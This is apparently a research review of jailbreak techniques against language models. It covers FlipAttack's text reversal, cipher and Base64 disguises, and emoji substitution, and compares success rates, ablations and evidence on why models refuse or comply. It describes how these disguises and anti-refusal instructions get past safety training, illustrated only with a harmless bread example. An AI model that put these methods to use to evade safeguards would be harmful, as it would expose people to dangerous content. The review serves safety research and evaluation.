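Llama 3.1 405B looks like the safest of the eight models in the GPT-4 column, most likely because it often misread the request and answered some other question. It was poor at restoring reversed text, and most of its answers were neither harmful nor refusals of the usual kind. Fewer than one in six used a listed refusal phrase. If misreading protected it, a more capable model would lose that protection.

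Liu and colleagues include misreadings of this kind among the failures they print. GPT-3.5 Turbo misread one harmful request as a question about professional development and gave career advice. GPT-4 misread another as a question about lowering taxes legally and discussed retirement accounts and charitable donations.

Mixtral, by contrast, could barely restore reversed text, yet the attack worked on 94% of requests. The version of the prompt used on Mixtral shows the request's two halves in plain English, and the model was easy to jailbreak anyway, since the best rival attack reached 87.69%. The GPT-4o result came from the same version, so neither figure is much evidence of how well reversal disguises a request. The other six models never saw the restored halves, and the results on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the clearest evidence that a capable model will decode a reversed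 request and then comply with it.

The worked examples also make a second version of the reading test unreliable, because they contained the two halves of the answer and a model could have scored well by copying them. With the examples in the prompt, Llama's match rate doubled to 90.5% and Mixtral's rose to 39.2%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that weaker models can learn the task with help.

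### When reasoning gives the request away

Liu and colleagues ran ablations in which they added the parts of the prompt one at a time. The results suggest that help with decoding can either raise or lower the attack's success rate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, each addition raised it when the whole string was reversed. The basic prompt worked on 30.58% of requests. Asking for steps brought this to 39.04%, adding the role brought it to 70.38%, and the worked examples added about 16 points more. Reversing only the word order, which is easier to decode, worked just as well without these additions, and the basic prompt alone reached the 88.65% reported in the main results.

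On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking for steps raised the attack's success rate by 16.92 percentage points. Claude could already restore reversed text almost perfectly when that was its only task, so the gain may come more from asking for a detailed solution than from helping the model read the text.

By contrast, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o mini fell almost to zero when the prompt asked the model to work step by step. Liu and colleagues think that the extra reasoning let the model detect that the task was harmful. This is plausible, because writing out the restored request puts it in plain words, the form that safety training taught the model to refuse. GPT-4 followed this pattern in one of the printed failures, where it wrote out the restored text despite an instruction not to, and then refused.

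But writing out the request doesn't always lead to a refusal. In two other printed examples, GPT-4 restated the harmful task in its first sentence and then answered it. GPT-4o mini's refusals mostly disappeared when the prompt added the structured role to the steps, which raised the attack's success rate back to about 60%. The role did nothing to hide the request, so the model must have been able to decode it and still comply. Its refusals therefore depended on the framing as well as on what it had understood.

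The worked examples made GPT-4o mini more likely to refuse. Liu and colleagues show two requests that it answered without the examples but refused with them, and they attribute the refusals to the plain-English half of each example. They also note that FlipAttack appeared less effective against OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

### Does noise on the left explain it?

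Liu and colleagues argue that language models read from left to right, much as people do, because they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Noise at the start of a sentence would therefore harm a model's understanding more than noise at the end. On this account, reversal works because it puts noise to the left of every letter.

To test this, the researchers added a string of random characters, as long as the prompt itself, before or after each of 100 harmless prompts. The perplexity of the whole text, computed with three Llama models and four guard models, averaged 74.75 for the plain prompts, 477.09 with the random characters after the prompt and 815.93 with them before it.

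These numbers would probably come out this way whether or not the theory is true. The probability of a token depends only on the tokens to its left, so noise on the left can change the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, but noise on the right cannot, even if it would thoroughly confuse a model that had to answer. The measure therefore captures only one of the two effects it is supposed to compare.

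In an invented example, a prompt and a noise string have ten tokens each, and the average negative log probability is 3 for the prompt's tokens and 9 for the noise. The prompt alone has a perplexity of 20. Adding the noise on the right raises the average over all 20 tokens to 6 and the perplexity to 403. If the noise comes first and makes the prompt's tokens a little harder to predict, at 4 instead of 3, the average is 6.5 and the perplexity is 665. More than half of the rise from 20 to 665 therefore comes from adding the noise, whichever side it is on. The rest comes from a small change in the predictability of the prompt, which the exponential magnifies. In the real figures, noise on the right produces 54% of the rise.

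A chat model answering a message has also processed all of it before writing its first word, unlike a model that is predicting the message token by token. The template tokens after the message can attend to any part of it.

### Perplexity and understanding

Liu and colleagues also used perplexity to argue that reversed requests are stealthier than other disguises. They take higher perplexity as a sign that a model understands the text less, but their own measurements, averaged over the same seven models, make this hard to believe.

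| Form of the request | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| ASCII codes | 4.13 |
| Base64 | 10.46 |
| Morse code | 11.81 |
| Plain English | 49.90 |
| Caesar cipher | 258.10 |
| Reversed | 809.67 |

Low perplexity does not show that a model understands a text. Morse code has lower perplexity than English for these models, but they don't understand it better. Its perplexity is low because it has very few symbols. A dot can only be followed by another dot, a dash or a space, so a model can predict the next symbol fairly well without understanding the message.

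Tests of actual understanding point the same way. Yuan and colleagues had people check 50 answers per cipher for whether they were natural and relevant to the question. GPT-3.5 produced no valid answers in Morse code, although Morse is highly predictable. GPT-4 managed 86% in Morse and 94% in the Caesar cipher, so it did better in the cipher with the far higher perplexity. And Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored reversed text almost without error. (These are different models from the seven that computed the perplexities, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights one would need.)

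Perplexity also doesn't predict which attacks work. ReNeLLM's prompts had an average perplexity of 15.56, well below that of plain English, and it was the second most successful attack in the comparison. The high perplexity of reversed text does show that such text is rare, which fits the idea that safety training seldom covered it. Liu and colleagues mention this as a second reason for their results, and it doesn't depend on a theory about left and right.

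### Broken words or unusual order?

Reversal may work because it breaks up the words that a model has learned to refuse. "Bread" may be a single token, for example, while "daerb" is split into several. Token counts are consistent with this explanation for the modes that reverse letters, which roughly double the number of tokens in a request. Reversing the word order barely changes the average, from 13.9 tokens to 14.1, because every word stays whole.

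Liu and colleagues seem to report that reversing word order was the strongest mode, though it should be the weakest if broken words were the main cause. They call the mode with the 65.99% average "flipping word", which most likely means reversing word order, since they have a separate name for reversing the letters within words. They suggest that it did best because weaker models could manage it. Broken words can't be the whole cause, but they may still add to the disguise on a model that can read all four modes equally well.

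The same result is hard to explain with the left-side theory. English requests tend to end with the thing the person wants, so in "bread for recipe a me Give", the most informative word, "bread", comes first, intact and with nothing to its left. If a guard or a model did read best at the start of a sentence, it should recognize the request more easily in this disguise than in the other three.

Lv and colleagues had by then run a more direct experiment. They kept their instructions the same and compared plain requests with disguised ones on the three Llama 2 models. Their four disguises kept each word intact but rearranged the words by reversing their order, sorting them by length, separating odd and even positions, or arranging them in a tree. Disguising the request raised the success rate by 24% with instructions in ordinary prose and by 63% with instructions in the style of code (apparently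 percentage points in both cases). Removing the function for undoing the disguise lowered the success rate by 39%, 47% and 30.5% on the three models. An unusual word order can therefore get past safety training on its own, and the attack works better when the model has help undoing it.

The Llama 2 models recovered the meaning of a reversed request more often than its wording. At most 5% of their restored requests matched the original exactly, but GPT-4 judged that 87% to 90% kept the meaning. That standard was lenient, because GPT-4 was instructed to accept a restored request if its topic was similar. Still, a model may be able to give the attacker a relevant answer without restoring the request accurately.

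### How much of the work does the reversal do?

FlipAttack's ablations vary the mode and the instructions, but they always reverse the request. They never test the same prompt with the request in plain English, so there is no way to tell how much of the 78.97% comes from the reversal and how much from the instructions to ignore safety and avoid the language of refusal.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives a reason to worry about this. They told GPT-4 that it was an expert in a cipher and would be communicating in it, but wrote everything, including the three unsafe examples, in ordinary English. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 70.9% of the time, about as often as with real ciphers. When they gave the unsafe examples without mentioning a cipher, the rate was 1.0%.

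That result was for GPT-4 in mid-2023, and the trick averaged only 5.22% when Liu and colleagues later ran it on their eight models. A comparison on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also suggests that the reversal contributes to FlipAttack's success. CodeChameleon forbids much the same refusal words as FlipAttack, but it worked on 22% of a set of 50 AdvBench requests, while FlipAttack worked on 84%. The two prompts differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reversal, but it does show that the forbidden words alone don't account for FlipAttack's result on Claude.

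A month after FlipAttack appeared, Huang (2024) tested reversal with a different prompt in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*. Huang tried 20 ways of transforming text on three Claude models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, including reversing the word order, the letters within each word and the whole string. The prompt explained each transformation using a harmless sentence and asked for the answer in the same form, so for reversals the model had to write backwards as well as read backwards. Many of the transformations did poorly on their own. But on every model, the share of requests for which at least one of the 20 worked was much higher than the success rate of the best single transformation.

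Huang then chained transformations at random and allowed 25 tries per request. This succeeded on 83.8% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91.2% to Claude 3 Opus, with the other three models in between. If all requests were equally hard and the tries independent, a 7% to 9% chance of success per try would produce these rates. FlipAttack succeeded on 88.08% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one try each, a far stronger result for a single disguise. Part of the difference may be due to Huang's test requests, which came from HarmBench, and to the models having to answer in code. The rest probably comes from FlipAttack's instructions, which Liu and colleagues had adjusted to each model.

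## Why reversal works on some 2026 models and fails on others

In 2026, FlipAttack still worked on most requests to some commercial models and failed almost completely on others. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak*, tested it on 19 models that accept both text and images. They used 750 harmful requests from HADES, with 150 each on violence, finance, privacy, self-harm and animals. They sent each request to each model once, as text, with randomness turned off, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers. The table shows seven of the results.

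| Model | Developer | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 93.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 83.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 73.47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27.73 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | OpenAI | 5.60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 1.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.07 |

With 750 requests, the gaps between the top, middle and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance. A second judge, GPT-5.4 mini, gave similar figures for the commercial models except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it put at 95.07%.

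A high success rate may depend more on how easy the model is to jailbreak than on reversal itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash also complied with 88.27% of requests when an older attack wrote them in an image, so it was easy to jailbreak without reversal. The image attack did much worse than FlipAttack on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (49.20%) and Llama 4 Maverick (33.20%), so reversal seems to help on those models. The comparison doesn't include results for plain requests, so it's unclear how many the models would have answered without a disguise.

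### Hiding the request without losing it

A disguise has to hide the harm in a request well enough to avoid a refusal, but the model must still be able to work out what the request is. Reza and colleagues call these two requirements concealment and reconstruction. More distortion usually improves concealment and makes reconstruction harder. If a model can give the harmful answer only after recovering the request, the success rate at a level of distortion *d* is a product:

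$$P(\text{success}\mid d)=P(\text{recovered}\mid d)\times P(\text{answered}\mid\text{recovered},d)$$

This example compares two versions of the model that refuses to give bread recipes. One reads disguised text poorly and the other reads it well, but both are equally willing to answer a request once they have decoded it. The percentages below are invented.

| Distortion | Answered if recovered | Weak reader: recovered | Weak reader: success | Strong reader: recovered | Strong reader: success |
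|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Light | 20 | 95 | 19 | 100 | 20 |
| Medium | 60 | 80 | 48 | 98 | 59 |
| Heavy | 80 | 30 | 24 | 85 | 68 |
| Extreme | 90 | 10 | 9 | 40 | 36 |

The model that is worse at decoding distorted text is most vulnerable at medium distortion, and the better one at heavy distortion. A third model might decode every request at every level of distortion and still answer only 2% of them, so heavier distortion would not raise the attack's success rate.

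The 2024 results fit this pattern. Reversing the word order worked best on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was poor at restoring reversed text. On GPT-4, which was much better at this, it was the least successful of FlipAttack's modes, as Husain (2025) points out in *Alphabet Index Mapping*. Husain also used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to measure how much of a request's meaning remains after reversal. On a scale where 1 means that the vectors of the original and reversed requests point the same way, reversing the word order scored 0.88, reversing the letters within words 0.76, and reversing the whole string 0.75. So reversed word order is the easiest of the three to read, and it also hides the least of the original meaning.

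Reversing letters hides a request very well. In tests by Reza and colleagues, the guard model WildGuard flagged 1.54% of letter-reversed requests as harmful, compared with 70.75% of requests with their words shuffled. But the target model also has to reconstruct the request, and whether it can depends on what it saw in pretraining and how complicated the disguise is. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decrypt only the kinds of cipher that occur in pretraining text. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues applied no more than one disguise at a time because chaining them tended to produce prompts that the models couldn't parse.

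### Larger models in the same family

If small models are safe only because they can't decode the request, the attack should succeed more often on larger models in the same family. Reza and colleagues tested two families of open models, InternVL3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, at several sizes. They repeated part of the test on AdvBench, the set used in 2024. The table shows success rates as percentages.

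| Family and test set | 2B | 4B | 8B or 9B | 14B | 35B or 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, HADES | 1.47 | 12.27 | 25.33 | not tested | 26.00 |
| InternVL3.5, HADES | 1.47 | 12.27 | 20.93 | 23.47 | 26.13 |
| Qwen3.5, AdvBench | not tested | not tested | 34.23 | not tested | 21.35 |
| InternVL3.5, AdvBench | not tested | not tested | 25.19 | 31.54 | 46.73 |

Success on HADES rises steeply up to 8 or 9 billion parameters, as expected. Larger models in both families were also better at restoring disguised requests. (The two families have identical rates at 2B and again at 4B, which may be a coincidence or an error in the table.)

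The pattern does not hold for Qwen3.5 above 9 billion parameters. Going from 9 to 35 billion added only five successes in 750 on HADES, and the success rate on AdvBench fell by 13 points. If the larger model restored more of the AdvBench requests, it must have answered a smaller share of those it restored. Better reading of reversed text can therefore help the attack at first and then stop helping, because the model also gets better at recognizing harmful requests. InternVL3.5's success rate on AdvBench, however, kept rising with model size.

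One measurement by Reza and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the formula. They asked models from these families to restore reversed requests, and the average score was 6.75 out of 100. A partial recovery earned half marks, so the models recovered at most 13.5% of the requests in whole or in part. Yet FlipAttack succeeded on 21% to 26% of HADES requests to the models with 8 billion parameters or more. Smaller models may have lowered the average score. The models also had to write the exact request on one line, and a model may understand enough of a reversed request to answer it without being able to write it out, as the Llama 2 models seemed to do in Lv and colleagues' experiment. The judge may also have wrongly counted some responses as successes.

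Size explains little of the difference between families. Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters, complied with 76.00% of the HADES requests, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, both with 8 billion, complied with 4.53% and 2.00%. Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any of them, but its result is close to that of Qwen3.5-35B.

The choice of requests also matters a great deal. With the same attack and the same judge, the success rate against InternVL3.5-38B was 26.13% on HADES and 46.73% on AdvBench. The gap between the HADES figures and the 2024 average of 78.97% therefore doesn't show how much more or less robust models have become.

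### Why GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resist

Trouble reading reversed text is a poor explanation for the results on the two GPT-5.4 models. The smaller model, nano, gave harmful answers to 42 requests, while mini did so for only 14. If reading ability were the limit, one would expect mini to have given more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best 2024 models could already restore reversed text almost perfectly.

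Difficulty decoding reversed text may partly explain the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found several complex ciphers that Anthropic's larger Opus 4.5 could decode and Haiku 4.5 could not. But reversal is much simpler than those ciphers, so this is weak evidence that Haiku can't read reversed text.

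The models may instead restore the request, recognise it as harmful and refuse. They may also refuse without restoring it, because FlipAttack's instruction to disregard safety is itself suspicious. Reza and colleagues used FlipAttack's official implementation, which had been public for well over a year. Timm and colleagues expect published prompts to stop working when copied word for word, because developers patch them. They also note that companies usually put further safeguards around the models they host, so a separate filter could have stopped some of the attempts.

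Haiku also resists attacks other than reversal. The four other existing attacks in the comparison each succeeded on at most 5.73% of requests to it, and *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports negligible success rates for jailbreak attacks on Claude models in general.

The scores don't show which of these explanations is right. The second judge gave Haiku's answers an average of 0.11 out of 10 for harmful detail, but a refusal and a harmless misreading would both score close to zero. Someone would have to read the failed answers and sort the refusals from the misreadings.

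### Evidence of refusal after decoding

Husain sorted the failed attacks on GPT-4 for a related disguise that turns letters into numbers. Two of its three versions also reversed the order of the words or of the numbers within each word. Each version was tested on 50 requests, and 18 attempts failed in total, 15 through refusals and three through decoding errors. Husain takes the refusals as a sign that GPT-4 had understood the request. But some were bare apologies, which a model can give in response to a strange block of numbers without having decoded it.

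*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) has the same ambiguity in a larger count. Maddula sent 300 harmful requests in Base64 to each of five small open models. They misunderstood 65.60% of the requests, handled 32.93% safely and gave harmful help with 0.13%. Mistral 7B had given harmful help with 91.00% of the same requests in plain English, so its safety training offered little protection. In Base64 it misunderstood 96.67%, and it answered one request about hacking with a recipe for tomato sauce. Gemma 2 9B handled 83.00% of the encoded requests safely. It may have decoded and refused many of those, but Maddula counts every short refusal as safe and acknowledges that such a refusal doesn't prove the model understood the request.

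Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested reading separately from answering. The disguised requests were Arabic and Hindi written in Latin characters, and English with digits in place of some letters. To test reading, Bin Safi gave a model a disguised request with four possible meanings and measured the probability it assigned to each. The model wrote no answer, so it could not refuse.

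Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the disguised Arabic requests, where guessing would give 25%. But it refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% when they were written in Arabic script. It rarely gave harmful answers. Across the ten models in the study, 64.2% of answers to disguised Arabic requests were off topic. A model that can decode a request when asked to may still not do so while answering, and the formula above should use its ability to decode while answering.

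Bin Safi then had five of the models decode 50 requests per disguise and sent each model its own decoded text as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and disguise. They rose most for Gemma 3 4B on the Hindi requests, from 34% to 86%, while the model refused 100% of the originals in Hindi script. More accurate decoding tended to restore more of the lost refusals.

This is the most direct evidence that decoding can trigger a refusal, but it covers other disguises and only open models with at most 27 billion parameters. FlipAttack also differs from those disguises in that its instructions for restoring the text should make off-topic answers less common, but tell the model to restore it silently. It is still unknown whether GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5 detect the harm without writing the request out.

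Refusals of disguised requests may not always depend on the ordinary refusal direction. When Bin Safi removed the direction found with Arabic requests from Gemma 2 9B, the model complied with all 17 of the disguised Arabic requests tested that it had previously refused. Removing the English direction undid only 12 of its 41 refusals of English requests disguised with digits, and none of 46 in Llama 3.2 3B. Both models understand text disguised with digits well, so models that understand a disguise well may have another way of refusing.

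### One try or five

Reza and colleagues gave FlipAttack one try per request, but gave five to the attacks that change the prompt at random and counted a success if any of the five worked. The extra tries can change which attack scores higher. On InternVL3.5-14B, Shuffle Inconsistency, an older attack that shuffles words and pieces of images, scored 29.33% to FlipAttack's 23.47%, but it averaged 12.93% over single tries. The order of the two attacks also switches on the 8B and 38B versions when single tries are compared.

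Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, give an exact formula for moving between the two kinds of score. If *k* of *M* stored answers to a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them contains at least one harmful answer is

$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

If one of five answers to a request is harmful, the estimated chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 20% with one try, 40% with two and 100% with five. The success rate is the average of these estimates over all requests. The rate for one try shows how often a typical answer is harmful, while the rate for several tries shows how often a persistent attacker succeeds. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a defence stopped 99.8% of individual tries, but 12 of 100 requests still succeeded within 100 tries each.

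The formula is useful only if the tries differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off, so the 100 tries amounted to one. FlipAttack would have had the same problem here because its prompt is also fixed. A fair five-try test would have to turn the randomness on or switch between modes. An attacker can do either, so the single-try rates probably understate how often FlipAttack can succeed over repeated tries.

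### The strongest models

Most of the models Reza and colleagues tested are small or built for speed, including all five from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Tests on stronger models cover disguised prompts in general, with no separate figure for reversal.

In mid-2026, Timm and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on leading models. Some included a text disguise such as Base64 or a letter-shifting code. The requests all concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and a combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in one area. No combination was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 combinations drawn at random were universal, as were 385 of the 500 chosen by an expert. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Google's models were again easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's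 and Anthropic's, so the split in the FlipAttack results probably reflects how much each company invests in safeguards as well as how its models handle reversed text.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed disguises and framings, including Base64, character ciphers and role-play, on 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success if four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%), so these methods worked on at most about 1% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Attacks in which another model kept rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers succeeded far more often, at 8.52% on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5.

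A single reversed prompt would probably do badly on these two models, though later versions may not be as resistant. Franco didn't test the fixed disguises on the newer Fable 5.1, but prompts that used persuasion worked on 7.63% of requests to it, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5. A different model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

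## Emojis in place of words

FlipAttack disguises the whole request, but an attacker using emojis can leave most of the sentence in plain English and hide only the words most likely to trigger a refusal. An emoji can stand in for a word, as in "Give me a recipe for 🍞". An attacker can also add emojis without removing any words, to break up the text or make it look playful.

In the tests so far, replacement has worked better than decoration. But replacing words usually means rewording the sentence too, and on some models the rewording mattered more than the emojis. (Emojis also affect the judging of answers: Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025), in *Emoji Attack*, found that judge models detected less harmful content when the answers had emojis inserted in them.)

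### 520 requests rewritten with emojis

The largest test of replacing words with emojis comes from Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, which the AI conference AAAI published in March 2026 as *When Smiley Turns Hostile*. They had a language model rewrite the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench with emojis. Some emojis replaced sensitive words, and others suggested something harmless, such as a riddle or a game. People then corrected any prompt that had lost its original meaning.

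To separate the effect of the emojis from that of the rewording, Cui and colleagues also tested versions of the rewritten prompts with the emojis turned back into words or deleted. For the model that refuses to give bread recipes, the versions might look like this:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | Give me a recipe for bread |
| With emojis | 🎮 Explain how to turn 🌾 and 💧 into 🍞 |
| Emojis turned into words | Game: explain how to turn flour and water into bread |
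| Emojis removed | Explain how to turn and into |

If the version in words works as well as the one with emojis, the rewording causes the jailbreak. The example also shows that an emoji's meaning depends on context. The emoji used for flour is officially an ear of rice, so the model has to work out the intended meaning from the rest of the sentence.

The seven target models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5 ("extremely harmful").

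| Model | Original | With emojis | Emojis turned into words | Emojis removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 65.76 | 14.00 | 13.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 47.50 | 16.32 | 15.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.69 | 65.19 | 55.19 | 21.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.00 | 64.04 | 42.76 | 24.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 28.46 | 2.34 | 7.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 40.19 | 16.33 | 16.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.00 | 39.81 | 30.25 | 32.51 |

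On GPT-4o, turning the emojis back into words cut the rate from 65.76% to 14.00%, so rewording accounts for about a fifth of the increase over the original requests and the emojis account for the rest. On Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell only to 55.19%, so rewording accounts for 83% of the increase. Rewording's share was 76% on Qwen2.5-72B, 66% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 8% on Llama 3 8B.

Averaged over the seven models, rewording explains about half of the increase, so comparing the emoji prompts only with the original requests makes the emojis' effect look about twice as large as it is.

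Qwen2.5-72B gave extremely harmful answers to 32.51% of the prompts with the emojis removed, even though removing them should leave a request that nobody can answer, as in the bread example. Including the emojis raised that rate by only about seven percentage points. In the example that Cui and colleagues print, the remaining words still describe misusing something for gain, so a model could infer the kind of request and answer some version of it. The judge may also have given the top score to harmful answers on a different topic.

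Two details of the test make the exact figures less certain. Cui and colleagues told the models to answer directly and briefly, because the models otherwise tended to explain the emojis at length. That instruction alone could have affected the answers, and it is unclear whether the original requests included it. Some of the control figures also don't fit 520 answers. For example, 14.00% of 520 is 72.8, which is not a whole number, and averaging over three runs doesn't produce 14.00% either, so the controls may cover a different number of answers. The gap on GPT-4o is too large for these problems to change the conclusion, but the seven-point gap on Qwen2.5-72B is less certain.

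### Other languages and other jailbreaks

Cui and colleagues also translated the text around the emojis into four languages for 50 of the requests. Averaged over the seven models, the share of extremely harmful answers was 51% in English, 48% in French, 44% in Spanish, 43% in Chinese and 36% in Russian. The emojis stayed the same, so an attacker can reuse them with little effort. But the researchers didn't test translated versions without emojis, so the results don't show how much the emojis contributed in each language.

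They then added emojis to prompts from three existing jailbreak methods. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and DeepInception places the request inside a fictional scene. Emojis raised the success rate in all 21 combinations of model and method, by 2 to 30 percentage points. The smallest gain is a single request out of 50, but an increase in every combination is very unlikely to be due to chance.

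The combinations did not always beat emojis alone. On GPT-4o, emoji prompts succeeded on 64% of the 50 requests, compared with 48% for PAIR with emojis and 60% for TAP with emojis. Cui and colleagues also conclude that emoji prompts outperform the older methods. This is true of GPT-4o, but PAIR alone matched emoji prompts on GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B and did better on Qwen2.5-7B (54% against 46%).

### Replacement against decoration

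To find out which of the two uses of emojis matters more, Cui and colleagues undid one use at a time in the same 50 requests. In the bread example, keeping only the decoration gives "🎮 Explain how to turn flour and water into bread", and keeping only the replacement gives "Explain how to turn 🌾 and 💧 into 🍞". The table shows the percentage of extremely harmful answers.

| Model | Both | Decoration only | Replacement only |
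|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 40 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 36 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64 | 56 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68 | 54 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 36 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44 | 10 | 44 |

Putting the sensitive words back lowered the rate by 18 points on average, while removing the decoration lowered it by about four. The difference was clearest on Llama 3 8B, where the attack failed completely without replacement but its rate did not fall without decoration. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two changes lowered the rate equally. With 50 requests, each answer changes the rate by two points, so most of the effects of decoration alone are too small to distinguish from chance.

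Cui and colleagues argue that decorative emojis still help, because prompts that kept them but had the sensitive words restored did better than prompts in which every emoji became a word. On GPT-4o, the success rates were 40% and 14%. But the 40% comes from 50 requests and the 14% from the larger test, and the pattern varies across models. The difference is under one point on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on Qwen2.5-72B the decorated prompts did much worse, at 10% against 30%. Testing the same 50 prompts without emojis would have settled the question.

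In the 2026 study of altered text described in the previous section, Maddula also put a short question frame with two emojis around each of the 300 harmful requests, without changing the wording of the requests. The table compares the percentage of harmful answers with and without this frame.

| Model | Plain request | With frame and emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.00 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.33 | 1.00 |
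| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.00 | 98.67 |

Across all five models, the rate fell slightly, from 22.87% to 20.27%. The models almost never misunderstood the decorated requests, so the rate fell because they gave more refusals and other safe answers. Mistral 7B became more compliant, but it had already answered nine in ten plain requests. The changes are statistically significant for Mistral and the two Gemma models but not for the Llama models.

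The emojis may have had little to do with the fall on the Gemma models. Maddula also put the requests in a similar frame with invisible characters but no emojis, and the rates fell almost as far, to 0.67% on Gemma 2 9B and 1.33% on Gemma 3 4B. The frame turns a normal instruction into an ungrammatical question, which may look suspicious on its own. Maddula therefore compares each altered version as a whole with the plain request and does not attribute the effect to any single change.

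These results suggest that scattering emojis around a request is not a reliable jailbreak, though carefully chosen emojis might still work. Maddula's emojis came from a fixed set of ten that included a skull and a flame, while Cui and colleagues chose theirs to make each request look harmless.

### Do the models understand the emojis?

A model might answer an emoji prompt because it fails to notice the harm. To test this, Cui and colleagues replaced only the sensitive words in 100 harmful requests with emojis and asked four models whether the emojis conveyed harmful intent. The table shows these recognition rates beside the success rates from the main test. The last column divides the success rate by the recognition rate. All figures are percentages.

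| Model | Recognised the harm | Extremely harmful answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65.76 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81 | 64.04 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65 | 40.19 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 28.46 | 69 |

The models that recognised the harm most often were also the easiest to jailbreak. This makes sense if a model has to understand a disguised request before it can give a harmful answer, as with reversed text. Recognition rates vary by a factor of two, but the ratio of jailbreak rate to recognition rate stays between 62% and 79%. If recognising harm is a fair measure of understanding the request, these four models differ mainly in how well they interpret emojis, and much less in how often they comply once they understand.

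That inference rests on only four models, and the two tests used different prompts. The recognition test also had no harmless emoji prompts, so the false positive rate is unknown. Asking a model about harm also directs its attention to it, which an ordinary request does not do. GPT-4o may be able to detect the harm in 87% of the prompts when asked about it, but fail to do so while answering them.

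### A less likely refusal

Cui and colleagues next measured how replacement affects the start of the answer. For 100 pairs of requests, identical except for the replaced words, they compared the probability of the first token of a refusal, *y*:

$$\Delta=\ln p(y\mid x_{\text{emoji}})-\ln p(y\mid x_{\text{original}})$$

A negative value means the emojis made the refusal less likely. For example, if the probability of opening with "I'm" falls from 90% to 45%, the value is −0.69. The values were consistently negative on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o. The GPT-4o measurement is less complete because OpenAI reveals the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens.

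This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. But a model that refuses less often must begin with a refusal less often, so the measurement describes the jailbreak more than it explains it. A model can also avoid refusing without giving a harmful answer. In one printed example, Llama 3 8B began with "Here's a post" and then repeated the emojis from the request without writing the post.

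The models' hidden states changed too. Cui and colleagues plotted the hidden state at the last token of each prompt using t-SNE, a method for showing data with thousands of dimensions in two. The original requests and the emoji versions formed separate groups. Cui and colleagues suggest that the emojis push a request outside the region that the model has learned to treat as unsafe. The plot can't confirm this, because harmless requests with emojis might also separate from harmless requests without them. Measuring the shift along the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did for a GCG suffix, would be a better test.

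### Why one word can matter so much

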